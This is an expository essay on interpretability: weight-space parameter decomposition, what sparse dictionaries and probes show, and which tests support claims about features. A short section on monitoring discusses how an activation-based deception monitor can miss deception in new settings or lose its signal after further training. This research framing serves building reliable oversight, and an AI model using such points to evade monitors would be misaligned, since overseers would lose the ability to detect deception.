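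The first method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), treated all the weights as one long vector and split it into components. The components had to add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any given input, and each should be simple. Components as large as the whole network are expensive to store, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) moved to smaller pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues use such pieces too. They write each weight matrix as

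W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that few subcomponents count as important, but it also requires the network's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unimportant ones is weakened or removed. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any weight between 0 and 1. There are too many combinations to test, so the method draws some at random and searches for others that damage the output as much as possible.

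An easier test would require only that the output stay the same when all unimportant subcomponents are removed together, but false descriptions would pass it. Suppose a layer multiplies a number by 3, and the data contain only the inputs 1 and 2. Someone could split the weight into a component of 3 for the first input, another of 3 for the second, and a remainder of −3. These add up to the correct weight, and each input gets the right output from its own component. Like the datapoint feature, this description is a lookup table of the data. But if the component for the second input stays on while the layer processes the first, the output is 6 instead of 3. The stricter test detects the error because the actual layer has no separate part for each input.

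The stricter test also catches components that cancel each other out. If one adds 2 to the output and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. When Bushnaq and colleagues built graphs of how subcomponents interact, they found that searching for damaging combinations was important for identifying which subcomponents mattered.

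### How far weight decomposition has come

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Unlike most transcoders, the method also covers attention, where many subcomponents span several heads. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas their comparison transcoders used nearly all the features they were given.

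The description is still far from exact. On held-out text, the original model had a loss of 2.71, while the model with only the important subcomponents had a loss of 2.94, about the same as the original model after 12% of its training. An algorithm that searched for a damaging combination of unimportant subcomponents found one with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and one with a divergence of 40 after 320 steps. The network's output can therefore depend heavily on parts that the decomposition labels unimportant.

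The researchers don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack, because a long enough search could exploit interference between parts that normally do nothing. They have no settled view of how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it depends on which combinations of parts someone would want to remove. They also point out that their graphs show how strongly subcomponents influence one another, but not yet what happens when several of them combine in a non-linear function. So even a good division of the weights isn't a full account of the computation.

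Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, studied a larger model by decomposing only the parts needed for chosen inputs. In a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, they looked for the weights that complete the standard Python lines "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", and found 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged.

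They then chose two pairs of subcomponents and swapped their output directions, rescaling them to fit. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with little effect on most other text. Training had not optimized for this result, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than a low KL divergence. However, the two completions are short and memorized, so they are easier to isolate than most of what a language model does.

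### The role of data in dividing the weights

In parameter decomposition, the components sum to the original weights whatever the data, a constraint that transcoders lack. But there are many ways to divide the same weights. Suppose a layer passes two numbers unchanged to later layers, which use both. One could divide it into a part for each coordinate, or into a part for the direction (1, 1) and a part for (1, −1). If the data contain only inputs such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first division needs one part per input and the second needs two. If the data contain only (1, 1) and (1, −1), the reverse is true. The data therefore determine which division counts as minimal, even though the layer is the same.

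*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* defines minimality over the inputs in the training dataset, so the decomposition depends on that dataset. Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 0). A component that reads along (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 5) then give identical results on the data, but on the input (0, 1) the first gives 0 and the second gives 5. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that components are arbitrary in directions the data never reach. When they decomposed the 12-layer model using only the two Python prompts, the components reproduced both completions correctly, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's predictions on other text. Their method avoids this by also training on ordinary text, with a catch-all component for everything the prompts don't use.

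A broad collection of text reduces the problem, but even a large collection leaves some directions unused. The result also depends on the random seed. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer model twice with different random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Because the division of the weights varies this much with the seed, we can't yet treat the subcomponents as the network's actual parts.

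Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that data should play a larger role because the weights alone do not specify which components the network uses. The activations have to supply this information. Their method trains an SAE together with a decomposition of a weight matrix. Each SAE feature switches one component on or off, and the active components have to reproduce the matrix's output. They applied the method to single matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B.

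They also ran the method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. In a test where a language model must pick out the one text in five that does not activate a component, that method scored 0.20, which is chance, while their own scored 0.62. The older method had worked on a whole four-layer model, so the result suggests it doesn't yet transfer easily to larger models.

However, Cao and colleagues left out the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that the output survive the removal of any combination of unimportant components, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Those requirements had ruled out the lookup table. The remaining loss is the squared error between the matrix's output and its reconstruction, averaged over the training text, plus the reconstruction error of an SAE. They show that a transcoder is a special case of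 their formulation. Their components have the form of weights, but they are trained to meet much the same standard as a transcoder and could fail in the same ways.

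## Whether the purpose of a description fixes its target

Parameter decomposition assumes that a description of a network should follow its mechanism. But someone who wants to know what people ask a chatbot about may not care how the weights work, and could still learn something from an SAE. This leads to a third dispute, over whether every dictionary has the same target or the target depends on what a researcher claims. Philosophers of science disagree about this for models in general. Neuroscientists and language researchers have also long argued about the difference between information present in a system and information the system uses.

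### The argument for a single target

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. The model's variables must correspond to actual parts or activities, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations. A model that fails this condition only describes the phenomenon, however accurate it is.

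Applied to sparse dictionaries, the argument has three premises:

1. Researchers train dictionaries to explain why a network produces its outputs.
2. An explanation has to cite whatever produces the thing it explains.
3. What produces a network's outputs is a fact about its parts and how they act on one another, and this fact is the same whatever anyone asks.

It follows that a dictionary should describe the mechanism. A dictionary that only reproduces activations or outputs would not yet explain anything.

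The first premise is the easiest to deny, since people also use dictionaries for other things. The second can also be disputed. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) analyzes a mathematical model that seems to explain something about neurons without fitting Kaplan and Craver's framework. Ross considers it a minimal model explanation, which shows why systems with different details behave alike. If such explanations are legitimate, one could explain a behaviour that many networks share without describing any network's mechanism.

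### The argument that the claim chooses the target

Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* starts with two computer models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. Ecologists wanted to know why these forests had patches of trees of different ages and species. In the first model, each square of a grid passes through four stages, from open ground to mature beech. When an old beech falls, the tree to its north may die from exposure to the sun. Patches form even when the starting arrangement is random. The second model adds height and storms, and predicts that a forest needs about 100 years to recover from an extreme storm.

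Neither model accurately describes a real forest, and ecologists never supposed that it did. Weisberg therefore proposes testing a different claim, which can be true or false: that a model is similar to its target, for a given purpose, to a certain degree. To measure the degree, he compares two kinds of features, attributes (such as patchiness) and mechanisms (such as the effect of the sun):

S = weight of shared features ÷ weight of all features, shared or not

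A model's purpose determines how much weight to give each kind of match between the model and its target. A how-possibly model, which shows one way something could come about, needs to match only the target's attributes, while a model of a mechanism needs to match the target's mechanisms.

The toy network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with a lookup table. We can count the 16 correct answers as shared attributes, and the network's two steps plus the transcoder's lookup as three unshared mechanisms. As a how-possibly model, the transcoder scores 16/16 = 1. It scores 16/19, or about 0.84, if every feature has equal weight, and 0 if only mechanisms count. The choice of weights changes the score, but not which features the transcoder shares with the network.

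Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims* makes a similar point about false assumptions. Biologists often assume that a population is infinite, which removes the effect of chance on which traits spread. The assumption is acceptable in an account of the role of natural selection, but not of the role of chance. For Potochnik, understanding a phenomenon means grasping a causal pattern that it really embodies and that one is asking about.

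Assuming that an SAE's reconstruction leaves nothing out is a comparable idealization. This may be harmless when studying one strong feature, but it rules out studying what the remainder x − x̂ does. Researchers can check whether the remainder matters for the output by adding it back and measuring the change, even if they don't know what it contains. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* for a broader view of such checks in physics, in which a check can justify an idealization without completely reversing it.

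The first premise of the purpose-relative argument is that every dictionary distorts something. The second is that a network involves many patterns of dependence: activations depend on text, outputs depend on activations, and a layer's output depends on its input. The third is that whether a distortion matters depends on which pattern the researcher is asking about. On this argument, a dictionary has no target until someone uses it to make a claim.

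Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, rejects the view that many descriptions can be useful but only the mechanism explains. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that haven't. One explanation is that sharing benefits a bat because others later return the favour. Another is that young bats inherit the trait or learn it from the adults that raise them. Both could be true, but neither answers a biologist's question about the other. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, also start from communication, and develop a formal account in which explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

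The same can happen with a language model. Its prediction of "sell" in a software licence may depend both on a route through certain features and on how often the licence occurred in its training text. We would use the route to predict what happens if someone removes a feature, and the licence's frequency to predict what happens if someone trains a new model without it. So even a request to explain an output can have different targets. But if someone asks how the trained network gets from this input to this output, the answer has to describe the network's steps, as Kaplan and Craver would require.

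### The decoder's dictum

In neuroscience, decoding means training a classifier to tell from brain activity what a person is seeing or doing. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They take a representation to be an internal state that carries information and has a role in the system because it carries that information.

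They reconstruct the argument for the dictum from four assumptions. The first is that successful decoding shows that the information is present. The second is that if the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it. The third is that to represent something is to carry information about it in a usable form. The fourth is that a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold, resembles the way one part of the brain reads another, so the brain can use any information the classifier can.

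Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. A linear classifier is a plausible model of a neuron, but it will use any difference between two conditions, including differences the brain doesn't use. In one brain-imaging study, a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from primary visual cortex and 65% from area MT+, even though MT+ is specialized for motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is present. Classifiers could not identify individual faces from brain scans of one region in macaques, although recordings from single neurons showed that the region represents them strongly.

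Decoding doesn't reveal the form of a representation either. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. The systematic mapping between the two schemes was enough for decoding to succeed, even though the schemes are different.

A link to behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is sufficient. In one experiment, researchers could decode a shape's category from two brain areas, but one of the areas carried this information only on trials that people answered correctly. That suggests people used the information in that area. But an area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues recommend testing a psychological model of how people use the activity. For example, if the classifier's boundary matches one that people use, they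 should respond faster to images whose activity lies further from it, and experiments have found that they do.

### Probes and removal tests

Language researchers had a similar debate about probes. In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) summarize two doubts: a probe can succeed even if the property it predicts has no causal effect on the output, and the probe might learn the property itself from accidental correlations. They add that researchers have nonetheless used probes to steer the output of transformers.

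A removal test addresses the first doubt. If w is the probe's direction, with length 1, the test replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (w · x)w

and runs the remaining layers. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the previous sentence had a plural subject, and the two numbers agree in 90% of texts. The later layers use only the first number, to choose between "is" and "are". A probe that reads the second number predicts the subject with 90% accuracy, but removing its direction, (0, 1), doesn't affect the verb.

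If the researcher removes (1, 0) instead, the network loses what it needs to choose the verb, but a new probe can still predict the subject with 90% accuracy from the second number. To remove all the information about the subject, the researcher has to keep training new probes and removing their directions until no probe succeeds, which in this example removes the whole activation. A change in behaviour might then come from the damage to the activation rather than the loss of that information, so researchers need to compare it with the effect of removing the same number of other directions. The 2026 probe study described earlier made this comparison for SAE features, using randomly chosen features as the baseline.

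### What carries over to dictionaries

A clearly labelled SAE feature is much the same kind of evidence as a successful probe, because both show that the activations carry some information. Bricken and colleagues argue that the network should be able to extract whatever an SAE's encoder can. This argument resembles the assumption that Ritchie and colleagues reject, and it leaves open whether the network does extract that information.

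The analogy has limits. A probe tests for a property that a researcher chose, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole activation from a few features. If one of those features corresponds to some property, that property probably accounts for a noticeable part of the activations, which a probe's success wouldn't show. Interpretability researchers also have exact activations, while a brain scan averages over many neurons. Ritchie and colleagues describe how this averaging may produce some of the differences that classifiers detect.

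The most important difference from neuroscience is that researchers can change any activation in a network, rerun the later layers and read every weight, so they don't have to infer from reaction times whether the network uses information. Neuroscientists may have to rely on decoding because they have no better test, but researchers who study language models rarely have that excuse.

### Four claims and their tests

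These debates separate claims that the word "feature" tends to merge. Each has its own target, and different evidence would refute it.

| Claim | Target | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain this regularity | A stated collection of texts | A fresh sample doesn't show the regularity |
| The activations carry this information | The activations at one layer for stated inputs | A stated kind of decoder does no better than chance on new activations |
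| The output depends on this feature | What the later layers do with the activations | Changing the feature has no more effect than equally large changes in other directions |
| The layer computes it in this way | The steps inside the layer | Changing a step has an effect that the description rules out |

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model trained on a large text collection that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE then trained on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE would probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax. Counting citations in new articles would test the first claim without using a network. If the feature identifies citations in articles the SAE never saw, the second claim is also true.

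The post infers that this is not a feature of the model, because the model had no use for a direction dedicated to it. But the model might still respond to the direction, for example because it overlaps with one for brackets, so the third claim has to be tested by removing the direction. The post proposes a stricter standard for the model's own features. Given five SAE features and five invented ones with similar properties, someone should be able to tell the two groups apart using the model and at most one prompt, without the dataset.

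The fourth claim is the hardest to test. Palumbo and colleagues propose conditions that a description of a network's steps should meet. Let f be a layer, h the step that is supposed to describe it, and α and α′ rules that translate the activations before and after the layer into terms a person can understand. For all but a small share of inputs from a stated distribution,

α′(f(x)) = h(α(x))

The network's output should also stay the same when h, translated back into activations, replaces the layer. They applied these conditions to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They described the first layer as parsing the formula and the second as trying out possible values of its variables, and this description largely satisfied the conditions.

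Palumbo and colleagues say that the conditions may not be sufficient, and the toy XOR network shows why. Suppose we describe the first layer as working out the final answer and the second layer as passing it on, and we translate the first layer's activations as "true" when e + f + g + h is at least 1.5. This description meets both conditions on all 16 inputs, but it is wrong about which layer combines the two comparisons. The translation rule combines them, which is the second layer's role in the network. The rule is only a linear classifier, which illustrates the warning that even linear classifiers can be too powerful.

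An intervention reveals the mistake. Suppose we run the network on one input where only a and b differ, so that e = 1, and on another where only c and d differ, so that g = 1. According to the description, the first layer's result is "false" in both runs, so combining e and f from the first run with g and h from the second should still give "false". But the second layer now receives a total of 2, so the network outputs "true".

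### Exploring a collection of text

Suppose a company runs an SAE on two years of chatbot conversations. A feature labelled "requests for medical advice" is active in 6% of the first year's conversations and 9% of the second year's. The claim that such requests have become more common is about the conversations. To test it, someone can read random samples from both years without knowing where the feature was active. If 7% of the conversations in each sample contain such requests, the samples show no sign of an increase, however well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

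For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the network ignores the feature, or whether an SAE would have found it in a transformer with random weights. An end-to-end SAE could be a worse choice, because its training discourages features that don't affect the network's predictions. This reverses the usual ranking of dictionaries, which is hard to explain if they all have the same target.

The network still affects the result, since an SAE can find only what the network's activations preserve. An SAE also tends to miss rare regularities, so the absence of a feature is weak evidence that the text lacks the corresponding regularity. Training a separate SAE on each year's conversations would be a poor way to compare the years, because changing the seed alone can produce different features. Running one dictionary on both collections and then checking the differences by reading the conversations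 is safer.

The post on model features describes a view on which SAEs are a useful tool for describing and manipulating activations, but not uniquely the right one. It accepts that on this view a feature needn't match anything the model uses. It objects that researchers often go on to claim that the model understands the world in terms of these features, which requires additional evidence.

### Monitoring a model

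A monitor has to raise an alarm when some property is present, and it can use a feature that doesn't affect the output. In the example above, the unused second number identifies plural subjects with 90% accuracy. As long as new texts resemble the old ones, a monitor only requires that the activations carry the information.

A description that is accurate for one set of inputs may not hold for another. Suppose that the hypothetical feature mentioned earlier, for strategic deception in games, is active in 95 of 100 deceptive game moves but in only 20 of 100 deceptive messages in business negotiations. The claim about games was true, but the developer needed one about negotiations. Only a test on deceptive messages from settings outside the SAE's training text would have revealed the difference.

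Further training could also remove a trace that the later layers never read, since losing it would not affect the model's output, and the deception could continue without it. A monitor that must stay reliable after further training should preferably track something the model needs in order to deceive, though it could still miss deception that arises in another way.

"Monitoring" is therefore too vague a purpose to determine a target. A developer also has to specify which inputs the monitor will encounter and which changes to the model it must withstand. Weisberg acknowledges a similar difficulty with the forest models. The ecologists who built the second model didn't know in advance which mechanisms mattered, and used it to find out.

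### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The two views largely agree about unfamiliar inputs. A dictionary that matches the outputs on its training text can fail elsewhere, as the transcoder for the absolute-value model did when it treated a repeated input as a special case. So someone who wants to predict new behaviour has a strong reason to ask how the network computes its outputs.

Even a correct account of the steps the network takes on familiar inputs may not be enough. Suppose a layer computes

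ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 10)

and every input in the data lies between 0 and 5. The second neuron is never active, so "the layer passes x on" is a complete account of what happens on the data. At x = 12, however, the layer outputs 14. The conditions of Palumbo and colleagues also refer to a stated distribution, so a description can satisfy them there and fail outside it. A researcher has to examine the weights that the data never activate or test the unfamiliar inputs directly.

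Weisberg recommends robustness analysis before applying a model's prediction to the world. Modellers change the parameters, the causes they include and the mathematical form, and check whether the prediction still holds. The ecologists varied 14 of the 16 parameters in their second forest model. For a dictionary, one could change the seed, the L0 and the type of SAE. A prediction that depends on one seed probably comes from the SAE. But agreement between SAEs wouldn't show that the network uses a feature, because they all learn from the same activations.

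### Whether any dictionary could fail

If a description's purpose determines its target, every dictionary seems to succeed at something. This is the strongest objection to the purpose-relative view, because a standard that nothing can fail would be useless. A researcher whose feature fails as a monitor could say that it describes the activations. If the feature reconstructs them badly, it might still be a good guide to the text. Even a dictionary of random directions will contain a few that line up with some concept.

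A description's purpose determines which claim it makes, but not whether that claim is true. Weisberg's hypotheses about similarity can be false, and Potochnik requires the phenomenon to embody the pattern. A feature meant to monitor deception fails at that purpose if it misses most deception, even if it is good for sorting transcripts. Its usefulness for sorting is a different claim that needs its own test.

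The reply works only if researchers state the claim before they see the results. Suppose someone tries a worthless feature on 20 unrelated tasks, each with a 5% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To rule out luck, the researcher would have to repeat the successful test on new data.

The objection also raises a risk that remains even with separate tests. A researcher can apply the label "deception" to text, then to activations, and then to what the model is doing, without running a new experiment. Requiring every dictionary to describe the mechanism would prevent this, but it would also rule out an SAE that correctly counts medical questions. It is enough to require evidence about the mechanism from researchers who make claims about it.
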